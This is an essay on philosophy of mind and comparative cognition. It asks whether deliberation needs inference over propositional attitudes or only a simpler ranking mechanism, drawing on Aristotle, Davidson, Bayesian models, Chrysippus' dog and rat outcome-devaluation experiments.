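# Does Deliberation Require Propositional Beliefs and Desires?

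## The question and the two answers

An agent deliberates when it considers more than one option and settles on one before acting. For example, a person who can't tear the tape on a package might consider using her keys, a bread knife, or scissors, and choose the scissors. People make choices like this many times a day, and many researchers think that some animals and some computer programs do too. The dispute is about what must go on inside an agent when it makes such a choice.

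Her choice can be described in at least two ways. In the first, she reasons. She wants the package open, she believes that a sharp edge will cut the tape and that the scissors have a sharp edge, and she infers that she should fetch the scissors. The second description replaces this reasoning with a ranking. She has a rough model, learned from past experience, of what leads to what. The model predicts the result of each action she could take next (tugging stretches the tape, keys tear it slowly, scissors open the package), some process ranks those results by how well they serve her goal, and she takes the action with the highest-ranked result. Someone watching her would see the same thing either way. Does deliberation require the inference, or is the ranking enough?

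### Attitudes and means

The states in the reasoning description are what philosophers call propositional attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* illustrates the term with Mary, who walks to the refrigerator because she believes that there is orange juice in it and wants to drink some. Each such state joins an attitude (believing, wanting, fearing) to a content that can be true or false and has reusable parts. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, because both thoughts have the same parts. For the present question, these parts matter at least as much as the content's being true or false. The belief that scissors cut tape and the belief that the scissors are in the drawer share a part, and the woman goes to the drawer because of an inference that depends on it. Philosophers call a belief inferentially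 promiscuous when it can combine in this way with any other belief or desire.

Fetching scissors to open a package is also a clear case of instrumental rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Such an agent also adjusts, so the woman should stop looking for scissors if someone else has already opened the package.

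"Suitable", though, can mean suitable given what the agent believes or suitable in fact. Someone who wants a gin and tonic, and mixes tonic with petrol that she takes for gin, acts coherently given her beliefs but has no good reason to drink the result. Philosophers who study coherence usually define it in terms of attitudes: an agent goes wrong if she intends an end, believes that she will reach it only by intending a certain means, and does not intend that means. On that definition, an agent without intentions and beliefs could not even be instrumentally irrational. On the looser definition, any system that has ends and finds ways to reach them qualifies. Much of the disagreement about animals and machines starts with this choice of definition, before anyone runs an experiment.

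### From Aristotle to Davidson

The idea that an action can follow from attitudes as a conclusion follows from premises goes back at least to Aristotle. In *De Motu Animalium*, chapter 7, he asks why thinking sometimes leads to movement and sometimes does not. He answers that two premises yield a deed in action, as they yield a truth in science. For example, I need a covering and a coat is a covering, so I need a coat; I ought to make what I need, so I make a coat. One kind of premise concerns the good (what the agent wants or needs), and the other concerns the possible (what is available to meet the need).

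Later readers named this pattern the practical syllogism and took it to describe human deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025) rejects that reading. Aristotle never used the phrase, and his subject in the treatise is what moves all self-moving animals, including insects. On this interpretation, the syllogism is an analogy for how an animal's perception of something it desires triggers movement. Morel (2008), in *The Practical Syllogism in Context*, likewise denies that the conditions for acting reduce to propositions or logical connections.

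The founding text of the inferential picture gives this reading real support. Appetite supplies "I want to drink", perception supplies "this is drink", and the creature drinks at once, with active desire taking the place of inquiry. But the later steps of the coat example look very much like planning backwards from a goal. For there to be a coat there must first be B, and for B there must first be A, so the agent begins with A. Martha Nussbaum and John Cooper have both interpreted the chapter in other ways.

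The modern version comes from a 1963 essay by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, which opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson argued that a person's reasons cause her actions, which many philosophers of the time thought impossible. He held that whenever someone acts for a reason, she has a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind (a desire, a sense of duty, a passing whim) and a belief that her action is of that kind. He called this pair the primary reason, and claimed that it both makes the action intelligible and causes it.

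His example is a man who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one action. The man's wish to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, even though both were the same act. So reasons explain an action only under some descriptions of it.

A person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it because of that reason. The woman in the kitchen may have been meaning all week to move the scissors to another drawer, but that wish may have had no part in her reaching for them. Davidson thought that we need the idea of a cause to distinguish the reason she acted on from one she merely had. Philosophers still often call this causal theory the standard story of action (Junker 2025, *How We Think*).

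Davidson's theory supports the claim that deliberation requires inference less than its reputation suggests. It gives every reasoned action a belief and a pro attitude, and Davidson says that one can always build a syllogism out of them. But he adds in a footnote that the syllogism is for him "only part of the analysis of the concept of a reason", whereas Aristotle, as Davidson read him, meant a piece of actual reasoning. On Davidson's account, someone can act from a primary reason without going through any steps, so the claim about inference needs a separate argument. By 1969 Davidson had also dropped the idea that the agent's reasons deductively entail the proposition that corresponds to the action. Separately, he came to deny that creatures without language have beliefs.

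The British philosopher John Broome holds that to reason is to operate on the contents of one's conscious attitudes by following a rule, an account Junker sets out in detail. Suppose a traveller intends to visit Venice, believes that this requires buying a ticket, and believes that buying the ticket is up to her. Following the rule, she forms an intention to buy the ticket. The same rule would work for opening a package with a pair of scissors, since it depends on the form of the attitudes and not on their subject. Broome also finds it plausible that a thinker needs language to keep such structured contents in mind. Many human choices may not meet this demanding standard, perhaps including the one in the kitchen.

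### The same choice as a sum

Decision theory offers a description of choice that looks neutral between inference and ranking. Let an agent have several possible acts, and let the world be in one of several states that she does not control. Each act, together with each state, gives an outcome. If $p(S_j)$ is the probability of state $S_j$, and $u(O_{ij})$ is the utility (the worth to the agent) of the outcome of act $A_i$ in that state, then the expected utility of the act is

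$$EU(A_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} p(S_j)\, u(O_{ij})$$

and a rational agent chooses an act for which this sum is highest. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, works through the case of someone who wonders whether to spend a year on a boat. She gives the boat an even chance of being seaworthy. Life on a sound boat is worth 200 to her, life on a storm-damaged one 20, and staying at home 100 whatever happens. The boat comes to 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, and she should go.

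The formula does not specify how an agent represents any of its terms. Richard Jeffrey, one of the founders of modern decision theory, treated acts, states and outcomes all as propositions. Leonard Savage, whose theory came earlier, treated an act as a function from states to outcomes, which could just as well be represented as a table. So the formula does not have to be read as a numerical version of Davidson's account, with probabilities as degrees of belief and utilities as strengths of desire. Junker does describe decision theory in roughly these terms, with belief-like and desire-like parts, and finds the same division in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from reward.

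As Thoma explains, many theorists require even less, only that the agent choose *as if* she maximised expected utility. A list of sentences, a grid of numbers or a network of neurons could each produce 110. So if an animal's choices fit the formula, that is evidence about their pattern, but we need further evidence to determine what produced them.

### The two views

On the propositional view, deliberation requires inference over propositional attitudes. On the precursor view, it requires only a simpler mechanism that fits means to ends without such inference. These are working labels, not names of schools, and writers who come close to one view often reject some part of it. Okrent, in *Building an Instrumentally Rational Agent*, ties genuine instrumental rationality to acting because of beliefs and desires, which sounds like the propositional view, and then credits New Caledonian crows with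 such rationality. *Reasons without language* comes nearer to the precursor view. It treats deliberation as a way of operating on series of associated representations and finds evidence of it in chimpanzees' tool use.

In 1975, the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave an early argument for a language-like medium of thought. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* reconstructs it, he argued that the only remotely plausible models of rational behaviour were computational, that computation needs such a medium, and that a remotely plausible theory is better than none. The argument became much less persuasive in the 1980s with the spread of neural networks, which compute without sentence-like representations.

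Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1988 argument from the way thoughts recombine has lasted better. Applied to choice, the argument is roughly that an agent that can combine any belief with any desire can work out how to achieve a new goal by a means it has never used, and that representations with reusable parts explain how it does this.

In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley accepts that animals lack this freedom but denies that they need it to act for reasons. An animal can occupy what Hurley calls an island of practical rationality, with reasons for action that hold in one kind of setting but do not carry over to others. For the reasons to be the animal's own, it must be able to make mistakes, and its reasons must be coherent to some degree, but inferential promiscuity is not required. If that is correct, an animal's failure to transfer a solution to a new problem shows only that its reasons have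 a narrow range.

The word "precursor" needs some care, because it can mean several things:

- *Earlier in evolution.* Ancestral animals had the mechanism before any creature drew inferences.
- *Simpler in mechanism.* The process needs fewer or cruder operations. This can hold of a computer program, which has no ancestors.
- *Part of the full capacity.* Human reasoning makes use of the mechanism, for instance to supply the options that a person then reasons about.

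An old mechanism can be more intricate than a new one. A part of something is also not always a smaller version of it (an engine is part of a car, but it carries nobody by itself). The precursor view depends on the claims that the mechanism is simple and that it is *sufficient* for deliberation. Evolutionary order does not establish sufficiency. A defender of the propositional view can accept that ranking is part of human deliberation while insisting that it becomes deliberation only when combined with inference.

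Each view may also be right about some cases. In *Two kinds of purposive action*, Stephen Butterfill observes that psychologists test particular theories of conditioned and reflex responses in the laboratory, but generally assume that purposive behaviour is all of one kind.

Oliver Sourbut, who writes on AI alignment, has proposed a minimal definition of deliberation. He defines it as any part of a decision algorithm that generates candidate proposals, promotes or demotes them by some criterion, and turns the result into activity. The proposals need not be sentences, or even actions. By this definition, the woman in the kitchen deliberates under either description of her, and so does natural selection, with combinations of genes as its proposals. Sourbut concedes that the definition covers more or less everything if degenerate cases are allowed, since even a rock has one proposal, which is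 to behave as rocks do. He calls one-proposal cases reactions and reserves "proper" deliberation for systems that generate several proposals.

Requiring more than one option rules out the rock, and requiring the process to settle on one option rules out natural selection, which shifts the balance among variants and rarely eliminates all but one. A program that stores one number for "left" and another for "right" and picks the larger still meets both requirements, although nothing in it concerns what lies in either direction. The precursor view has to exclude that program or it becomes trivial. The natural way to do so is to require that means fit ends, so that the ranking depends on what each option leads to and what that result is worth to the agent now. Psychologists test for something close to this, which they call goal-directed action.

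### Three questions that run together

Arguments about deliberation often conflate three questions: whether a system represents anything, whether its representations are propositional in format, and whether it draws inferences over them. Answering yes to one does not imply answering yes to the next.

Maps illustrate the difference between representing something and representing it in propositional format. A map's parts combine meaningfully, and a map can be wrong. But it has no obvious sign for "not", "or" or "if", and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the negation of a map is not a map. Some philosophers do find predicates in maps, so the point is open to challenge. An animal that navigates by an internal map therefore represents its surroundings but may have nothing in the format that Broome's rule requires.

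Propositional format and inference can each occur without the other. A machine might store the sentence "if the package is taped, fetch scissors" and merely look it up, without making any real inference. Junker argues that transitions that run through a map, rather than sentences, can be reasoning because they respond to earlier states, are subject to norms of reliability and value, and lead the thinker to take the conclusion as supported. This view rejects the propositional account but still sets demanding conditions for reasoning, so neither label fits it well.

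Daniel Dennett reported that the designer of a chess program said of a rival program, "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful, since an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board, but nothing in the rival program corresponded to the sentence. Fodor answered by distinguishing the representations that a system works on from the rules by which it works. The program represented positions on the board, and the early queen was a by-product of how it handled them. Similarly, if a belief would make sense of what a dog or a crow does, that is only a reason to look for that belief.

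What, then, should one ask of a particular agent? Seed et al. (2011) ask of animals whether they can act now for the sake of an outcome that has value mainly in the future, whether they can integrate disparate information, and whether they recognise when they know too little to choose well. Those questions concern how good a decision-maker the animal is. The dispute between the two views calls for some others:

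1. Does the agent have several options in play before it acts, or does the situation set off a single response?
2. Does its choice change when an outcome loses its value or a route closes, and does it change before new rewards could have taught it to?
3. What must it store in order to choose as it does, and in what format?
4. Can it use what it stores in the service of any goal, or only in the setting where it learned it?
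5. Could a mechanism without inference over propositional attitudes produce the same behaviour, and if so, what observation would tell the two apart?

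## A dog at a fork in the road

A dog tracking its prey by scent comes to a place where the road splits into three. It sniffs at one path and then another, finds no scent on either, and runs down the third without stopping to sniff. Slovaronline's *Animal Thought* presents the story as an ancient defence of the idea that animals are rational. Tradition credits the story to Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher of the third century BC who helped to found the logic of "or", "not" and "if".

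If the dog reasoned its way down the road, its reasoning went something like this:

1. The prey went down path A, path B or path C.
2. It did not go down path A.
3. It did not go down path B.
4. Therefore it went down path C.

This is a disjunctive syllogism, whose simplest form is "P or Q, not-P, therefore Q". It is valid whatever P and Q are. The philosopher Andrew Aberdein reports that scholars at Cambridge debated whether dogs can reason this way before King James in 1615. John Preston of Queens' College argued that a hound has the major premise in its mind (the hare has gone this way or that), "smells out the minor with his nose", and follows the conclusion with its mouth open.

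The dog's choice of path C is less interesting than its failure to sniff there. Any dog that had found no scent on the first two paths and still wanted its prey would probably try the last one, but one would expect it to sniff there as well. This dog runs as if it already knew where the prey was, and an explanation of its behaviour has to cover the missing sniff. The story is only an anecdote, though, and nobody counted the dogs that did stop to sniff.

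### Whether a dog can believe anything

Davidson held that a creature without language has no beliefs, so in his view the dog has no premises to reason from, and the question of its logic does not arise. His essay "Rational Animals" discusses a different dog, which the American philosopher Norman Malcolm had imagined chasing a neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and disappears up a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, puts its paws on the oak and barks up at the branches. In Malcolm's view, the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

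Davidson objected that beliefs come in networks. To have a belief about a tree, a creature needs many other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow or that they burn. No particular one is required, but without a good number of them, nothing makes the belief a belief about a *tree*. Suppose also that the oak is the oldest tree in sight. We could ask a person whether they believe that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, but it is hard to see what would settle the question for the dog.

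He did not regard this as decisive, since a rich enough pattern of behaviour might in principle support such a network without speech. His main argument is shorter. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs it as follows:

1. Any creature with propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. Any creature with beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. Any creature with the concept of belief has language.
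4. Therefore any creature with propositional attitudes has language.

The argument is valid, so whether it succeeds depends on the two premises about the concept of belief. Davidson appealed to surprise to show that believers need this concept. If someone believes there is a coin in her pocket and then finds the pocket empty, she is surprised because she notices that her belief was false, and noticing this means having a thought about a belief.

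To show that the concept needs language, he argued that a creature gets the idea of a mistake only by comparing its own responses to the world with those of another creature. Murphy illustrates this in *Donald Davidson* with monkeys that scream when they see a lion. In poor light, one monkey reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle. A companion that sees the lion clearly then has an example of a mistaken response. A monkey on its own could make the same error and suffer for it without being able to think that it had made one.

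Jonathan Bennett (1985), in *Critical notice of Davidson’s Inquiries into Truth and Interpretation*, found an ambiguity in an earlier version of this argument. Davidson says that nobody can have a belief without understanding the possibility of being mistaken. This is reasonable if it means that a creature that thinks the cat is up the tree must be able to think that perhaps the cat is *not* up the tree, which is still a thought about the cat. But Davidson needs the creature to think about its own thought, and to grasp that it may be wrong *in thinking* that the cat is up the tree. Bennett could not imagine anyone accepting this second claim unless they had been misled by the ambiguity.

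Bennett also described a use for the concept of belief that doesn't involve speech. We explain an animal's movements by its goals, but it often fails to do what would achieve them. So we suppose that it does what it *believes* will achieve them, and we work out which errors and gaps in its knowledge to expect in different situations. The dog barking at the wrong tree fits this description well.

Roskies uses experiments with children to argue that at least one premise is false. Two- and three-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", so they presumably have beliefs. But on the standard tests, children can't attribute a false belief to someone else until they are about four. If those tests are right, children have beliefs before they have a full concept of belief. Some newer tests suggest that infants understand false beliefs before they can talk. If those are right, the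 concept doesn't require language.

Davidson may have meant something weaker by the concept of belief, perhaps only a grasp that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. But in that case, creatures without speech seem able to be surprised. In one experiment, five-month-old infants saw two toys go behind a screen and looked longer when the screen came down and only one toy was there.

A defender of Davidson could answer that the infants' longer looking shows only that something clashed with an expectation, not that they noticed they had been wrong. That is a fair point about the experiment. But if an infant without the concept of belief can have expectations that turn out to be wrong, it already has something very like beliefs.

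In *Animal Minds*, Hans-Johann Glock opposes what he calls "lingualism", the claim that, on conceptual grounds alone, believing, desiring and intending require a public language. In an earlier paper, *Animals, Thoughts and Concepts* (2000), he accepted that Davidson's points about networks and fine distinctions help to show which thoughts need language, but denied that they rule out simple thoughts without language. Hurley's idea of islands of practical rationality likewise allows for reasons that connect with only a few others.

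In *Thoughtful Brutes*, Bennett (1988) conjectures that many animals have beliefs, but suspects that only language could show that a creature has general thoughts or thoughts about the past. A dog may hide from a man who looks like someone who kicked it yesterday, but it need only think that this man is dangerous, not that someone like him kicked it yesterday. The first premise of the dog's syllogism is about where the prey *went*, so if Bennett is right, we would have no grounds for attributing that thought to the dog. Putting the premise in the present tense (the prey is down one of these paths) would remove the reference to the past, but the premise would still involve an "or".

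Daniel Hutto (2013), in *Why believe in contentless beliefs?*, agrees that Malcolm's dog believes something, but denies that its belief has content that could be true or false. He sees no principled way to decide whether the dog is wrong about a cat or about "something chaseable", or whether its belief would have been different if it had chased a squirrel up the tree and everything else had happened in the same way.

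Some philosophers try to use biological function to settle what a state represents, so that it represents whatever evolution or learning shaped it to respond to. Hutto thinks this explains what the state is directed at, but not how the dog conceives of it. He concludes that the most basic beliefs are directed at situations without describing them. Peter Carruthers takes nearly the opposite view and credits even honeybees with thoughts built from concepts such as nectar, north and hive.

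If Hutto is right, Chrysippus' dog has beliefs but does not reason by syllogism, because attitudes without content do not stand in logical relations to one another. But this makes the dog's behavior at the fork harder to explain. The dog finds no scent at A or B, and the two failures together change what it does at C, where it has not sniffed. Being directed at a situation may be enough to explain why a dog barks up a tree, but at the fork, something in the dog has to keep track of three places and how a finding at one bears on the others.

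### Three ways down the third path

José Luis Bermúdez proposed a simpler kind of logic in *Thinking Without Words* (2003). In *Chrysippus' dog as a case study in non-linguistic cognition* (2009), Michael Rescorla places Bermúdez between philosophers like Davidson, who think cognition requires language, and philosophers like Fodor, who see no difference in kind between thinking with and without language.

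Ordinary negation applies to a whole sentence, as in "it is not the case that the prey is on path A". Bermúdez suggested that an animal could instead use pairs of contrary states, such as present and absent, or safe and dangerous. It could then represent the prey as absent from path A by attributing one state rather than the other, with no separate sign for "not". He added a primitive conditional based on an animal's sensitivity to what causes what. On this account, the dog reasons that if the prey is absent from A and B, it is present on C. The prey is absent from A and B, so the dog concludes that it is present on C.

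This removes the "or" and the "not", but it works only for pairs like presence and absence, where one or the other must hold. Other contraries can both fail to hold, as when water is neither hot nor cold. If the dog has never seen this fork, it also can't have learned the conditional there. It has to construct the conditional on the spot from the fact that there are three ways out, which is the information the "or" carried. Bermúdez is still describing inference over structured contents, so his account lowers the demands of the propositional view more than it offers an alternative to it.

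Rescorla departs further from the syllogism. He draws on robotics to argue that probabilistic reasoning over a cognitive map would explain the dog's behaviour equally well. A robot can navigate a building by storing a map, assigning probabilities to positions on it, and updating them with each sensor reading. The dog might track its prey's position in the same way.

Let $H_A$, $H_B$ and $H_C$ be the three possible routes of the prey, each with a starting probability of one third. Let $e$ be the dog's failure to find a scent at path A. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each route:

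$$P(H_i \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(e \mid H_j)\,P(H_j)}$$

If the dog never misses a trail, then $P(e \mid H_A)$ is 0, and the other two likelihoods are 1. The probability of A falls to 0, and B and C rise to one half each. When the dog finds no scent at B either, C rises to 1, the same result as the syllogism's.

But a dog can miss a scent. Suppose it overlooks one real trail in ten and never smells a trail that isn't there. After it finds nothing at A, the probabilities are about 0.05 for A and 0.48 each for B and C. After it finds nothing at B, they are about 0.08, 0.08 and 0.83. The dog will run down C without sniffing if the delay would be worse for it than a 17 per cent chance of being on the wrong path. If it overlooked half of all trails, the probability of C would reach only 0.5, and another sniff would probably be worth the time. So this account predicts that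 the dog should sniff at C when the scent is faint. The plain syllogism doesn't predict this, though its defender could add that a dog accepts "it did not go down A" only when it is sure enough.

The updating is plainly inference in the statistician's sense, but it is less clear whether it operates on propositional attitudes. "The prey is on path C", held with a confidence of 0.83, looks much like a belief. Something of the "or" also remains, because the rule makes the three probabilities add up to one, which treats the paths as the only possibilities. Rescorla's side can reply that this constraint belongs to the way the system updates, and that the dog needs no symbol for "or" that it could use in other thoughts. *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (Rescorla 2024) describes models of perception, motor control and navigation in which mental processes conform to Bayesian norms at least approximately,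 but this conformity does not settle the format of what a system stores.

The dog could also have used a much simpler method. If it avoids any path where sniffing has just failed, it will end up on path C without representing the prey's position. This explains why the dog takes path C, but not why it doesn't sniff there first. Habit could explain that, since perhaps dogs that have hunted at many forks have learned that dashing down the last path tends to succeed.

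Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, proposes a test that could help us choose between a story like this and one that credits the dog with a conclusion about its prey. We should attribute a belief to an animal only if the situations in which it shows the relevant behavior have nothing simpler in common than what the belief is about. The dog's behavior at a single fork can't pass this test. But suppose that the dog also went straight to the last of four burrows, and ran down the last path when it could *see* that the other two were empty. These situations share no smell or sequence of movements, but in each of them the dog has evidence against every place but one.

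Avoidance would not meet the precursor view's standard either. To meet it, the dog would have to rank the options based on what each leads to, and a dog that merely avoids A and B has no information about what is down C.

### What a map can express

Rescorla's explanation works only if a map can carry the information the dog needs. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp has examined what maps can express, and Junker builds on her work. Camp uses a blue blob on a road map to show how a map's parts combine. The blob represents a lake at a crossroads if it is beside two crossing lines, or a lake between two roads if it is between two parallel lines.

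A map also relates every marker to every other, so moving one changes its distance and direction from all the rest at once. Beliefs in the form of sentences can be inconsistent. For example, a person might believe that penguins are birds, that penguins can't fly, and that all birds can fly. Maps can also save work. In Junker's example, someone hears that Asha is in a café, that Bengi is in a library, that a park lies west of the café, and that the library lies further west still. Working out from these statements that Bengi is west of Asha takes several steps, but one can see it immediately on a map.

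Maps are much worse at expressing anything that has no definite place. A map can't easily show that someone, somewhere, is drinking coffee, because a marker has to go at a particular point. Maps can express conditionals, but only clumsily. One could show that Asha will go to the café if she wants coffee by colouring Asha and a coffee symbol red and her route blue, with red marking conditions and blue marking their consequences. The next conditional would need a new pair of colours, and the map's user would need a list of which colours go together. Junker doubts that anything in the brain corresponds to such devices.

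The fork raises this problem because an ordinary map can show the prey on path A, B, or C, but cannot show that it is on one of the three without showing which. A path that the dog has searched and one that it has not reached may also both appear as empty road. Rescorla's probabilities solve both problems because they work like shading that is darker where the prey is more likely to be. If this shading is part of the map, the dog's map can express more than an ordinary one, but if the probabilities are stored separately, much of the choosing happens outside the map.

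### Whether moving across a map is reasoning

Junker's argument that such a process can be reasoning starts from three claims that cannot all be true:

- To reason is to apply rules to propositional attitudes, or to what those attitudes are about.
- A thinker can reason by means of a cognitive map.
- Such maps have neither a logical nor a propositional structure.

Defenders of the rule-following account, such as Broome, can maintain that all reasoning consists in following rules over propositions and deny that anything done with a map is reasoning. Junker accepts that some reasoning consists in following such rules, but denies that all of it does.

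Junker has to explain what separates reasoning from a mere series of thoughts. The thought of salt may bring pepper to mind, but nobody *infers* pepper from salt. The usual explanation is that an inference follows a logical rule. He replies with a distinction from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Modus ponens ("if P then Q; P; therefore Q") is a good step whatever P and Q are about. The step from "Cyrus is a dog" to "Cyrus barks" is good only because of what "dog" and "barks" mean and because dogs generally bark. Someone who takes this step responds to the content of the earlier thought without relying on logical form.

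On Junker's account, steps across a map can be of this second kind. They often begin with a question, such as how to get from one place to another, and curiosity can raise such a question in an animal without language. The animal searches its map until it reaches a state that answers the question. At the fork, the question would be where the prey has gone, and the answer would be path C.

The steps also have to respond to rational norms. Here Junker cites brain recordings of people replaying sequences of places. Wimmer and colleagues found that people replayed possible future paths more before a decision when planning offered greater benefits. Recordings from rats at maze junctions raise the same issue in animals. Finally, many philosophers think that a reasoner must take her conclusion to be supported by the steps before it. Junker suggests that a feeling of confidence or reliability could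 play this role, though he leaves open whether reasoning requires it.

A defender of rules might reply that a traveller with a map does reason, but only *about* the map. On this view, she intends to reach a place and believes that following the map is the way to get there, so she intends to follow it. Junker answers that this inference would be just as good if she had a guide or a row of signposts instead of a map. The inference does not explain how she finds the route, which depends on the map's geometry.

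This answer seems right but incomplete. Following a logical rule is one way for a step in thought to respond to content, and Junker gives good reasons to think there are others. But his conditions may count too many things as inference. A satellite navigation system also produces an answer that fits the question, and engineers adjust it for accuracy. Requiring a felt sense of support would exclude it, but Junker does not insist on that condition. Nobody knows whether a dog has such a feeling at a fork, although running on without sniffing is how we would expect a confident dog to behave. If Junker is right, the dog still draws an inference, though not one over propositional attitudes.

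### Screens and cups

Several psychologists have turned the story into an experiment. The version closest to the original is in Watson and colleagues' (2001) *Distinguishing Logic From Association in the Solution of an Invisible Displacement Task*, where dogs and children aged four to six searched for an object that could have been behind any of three screens. A searcher that finds nothing behind two screens and concludes that the object must be behind the third should speed up. If each failure merely weakens a learned link between looking behind screens and finding things, the searcher should slow down. The children tended to speed up, and the dogs tended to slow down.

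That counts against both the syllogism and the updating account of these dogs, since updating also makes the last screen more promising after every failure. A hound following a scent may do better than a pet looking behind screens, but these dogs did not behave like the dog in the story.

Apes have done better on a simpler task. In *Inferences About the Location of Food in the Great Apes*, Call (2004) tested thirty chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orang-utans with two cups, one of which held food. In the important trials, Call either showed them that one cup was empty or shook the empty cup, which made no noise. As a group, the apes chose the other cup, although they had neither seen nor heard the food. Control tests indicated that they were not simply avoiding any cup that made no noise when shaken.

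With only two cups, though, an ape that avoids a cup it knows to be empty will be right every time, whether or not it draws any conclusion about the other. Mody and Carey (2016), in *The Emergence of Reasoning by the Disjunctive Syllogism in Early Childhood*, dealt with this by using four cups in two pairs. They hid one reward in each pair and then revealed that one cup was empty. Call that cup A, its partner B, and the other pair C and D. Cup B must hold a reward, whereas C and D each have an even chance. The possible strategies predict different rates of success:

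| Strategy | How often it picks B |
|---|---|
| Avoid A and choose at random among the rest | One time in three |
| Infer that the reward is in B, since it is not in A | Every time |
| Update probabilities and take the likeliest cup | Every time |
| Take whichever cup is paired with the one just opened | Every time |

Toddlers of 23 months had passed a two-cup test. With four cups, children aged three to five chose B more often than chance, but children of two and a half did not. The younger children's success with two cups may therefore have come from avoiding the empty cup. *Reasoning Through the Disjunctive Syllogism in Monkeys* (Ferrigno et al., 2021) reports that baboons succeeded at a task similar to the four-cup one. This is good evidence that an animal without language can do more than avoid an empty cup.

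The result is weaker evidence that the baboons used a syllogism. Rescorla had already criticised arguments from experiments that echo Chrysippus' story, and his alternative, probabilistic updating, fits the four-cup experiment too. When A turns out to be empty, an updating system raises the probability that B holds the reward from one half to 1, and leaves C and D at one half. An experimenter can rule out the strategy of always taking the opened cup's partner by sometimes opening a cup that *does* hold the reward, since its partner is then the worst choice.

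To distinguish the syllogism from updating, an experimenter would need to use unreliable evidence. Suppose the animal gets only a brief glimpse into A, so that it would miss a reward there half the time. If it sees nothing, the probability of B is two thirds. An animal that updates should sometimes choose a smaller reward that it can see over the gamble on B, and do so more often as the glimpses get worse. An animal that just accepts "not in A" should keep choosing B. But if the animal's beliefs came in degrees, it could trade off the rewards in the same way while still reasoning with sentences, and we couldn't tell from its choices alone which format it used.

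## A rat that stops pressing a lever

A hungry rat presses a lever and receives a food pellet. It may be pressing because it expects a pellet and wants one, or because it has pressed so often that the sight of the lever triggers a press. As long as the pellets keep coming and the rat keeps liking them, nobody can tell which by watching. In 1981 two psychologists, Adams and Dickinson, distinguished these explanations by taking the rat away from the lever and changing how much it valued the pellets, a procedure called outcome devaluation.

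### Spoiling the food

Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe an experiment by Adams and Dickinson. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then let one group eat pellets with no lever present and injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. Over several such pairings, these rats lost their taste for the pellets. Control rats were injected too but kept their taste for the food they had worked for, so illness alone could not explain a difference between the groups. All the rats then went back to the lever, which no longer produced anything. Those that had lost their taste for the pellets pressed less than the controls.

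A habit, in the psychologists' sense, cannot produce this result. According to the law of effect, a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and whatever the animal has just done there. The connection contains no information about what the reward was. In a simple version, let $h$ be the strength of the rat's tendency to press when it sees the lever. After each press, $h$ moves some way towards the reward $r$ that followed:

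$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(r - h)$$

where $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the speed of learning. The illness came after eating and not after pressing, so it gave the rat no occasion to update $h$. Both groups should therefore start the test pressing equally, and since neither gets any food, their pressing should fade at the same rate.

Now suppose the rat stores how likely a press is to produce a pellet and how much a pellet is currently worth to it. It can then multiply the two to get the expected utility of a press. If one press in ten produces a pellet and a pellet is worth 10, a press is worth 1. If illness lowers the pellet's worth to −5, a press is worth −0.5, and the rat can work this out without pressing again.

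The lever must produce nothing during the test, because otherwise a rat pressing out of habit could pass it. A pellet that disgusts the rat would punish each press, making $r$ negative and reducing $h$. *Stimulus control of habits* reports an experiment in which this happened. Rats learned which of two levers to press in the presence of each of two stimuli, and some then acquired an aversion to the pellets. With no pellets on offer, the averse rats pressed as much as the others. They pressed less once pressing produced pellets again, so the rewarded test alone would not have revealed that the pressing was a habit.

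Long training makes habits of this kind more likely. Dickinson argued in 1985 that this is because a practised rat presses steadily and so no longer experiences what happens to the food when its pressing varies, not because of the amount of training itself. A novice rat presses in bursts, and the food comes and goes with its pressing. Dickinson also found that even short training favours habit if pressing faster brings in hardly any more food, as when the lever delivers food only after an interval has passed. The same movement can therefore be a goal-directed action in one rat and a habit in another.

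Lever pressing can also be partly habitual and partly goal-directed. Rats that no longer like the pellets usually press less but do not stop, which is odd if pressing is purely one or the other. Butterfill (2022), in *Lecture 02*, explains this by supposing that a goal-directed process and a habitual process influence a single action at the same time. Theories of this kind are common, and Perez (2019), in *A Theory of Actions and Habits*, also assumes several systems.

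### What pressing does and what food is worth

In 1990, Dickinson and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed two criteria for treating an animal's behaviour as intentional action. The belief criterion requires the behaviour to depend on the causal relation between the action and its outcome. The desire criterion requires it to depend on the outcome's current value. Devaluation tests desire most directly, but it also bears on belief, because spoiling the pellets could hardly affect pressing in a rat that had not connected pressing with the pellets.

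A more direct test of belief changes what pressing does and leaves the food alone. Psychologists call it contingency degradation, and they often measure the contingency as a difference between two probabilities:

$$\Delta P = p(\text{food} \mid \text{press}) - p(\text{food} \mid \text{no press})$$

Suppose a rat gets a pellet in 10% of the seconds in which it presses the lever, and never otherwise. Then $\Delta P$, the chance of a pellet with a press minus the chance without one, is 0.1. If the experimenter starts delivering free pellets at the same rate in the seconds without a press, $\Delta P$ falls to 0. Pellets follow presses as often as before, so a simple habit should survive, but pressing no longer gains the rat anything.

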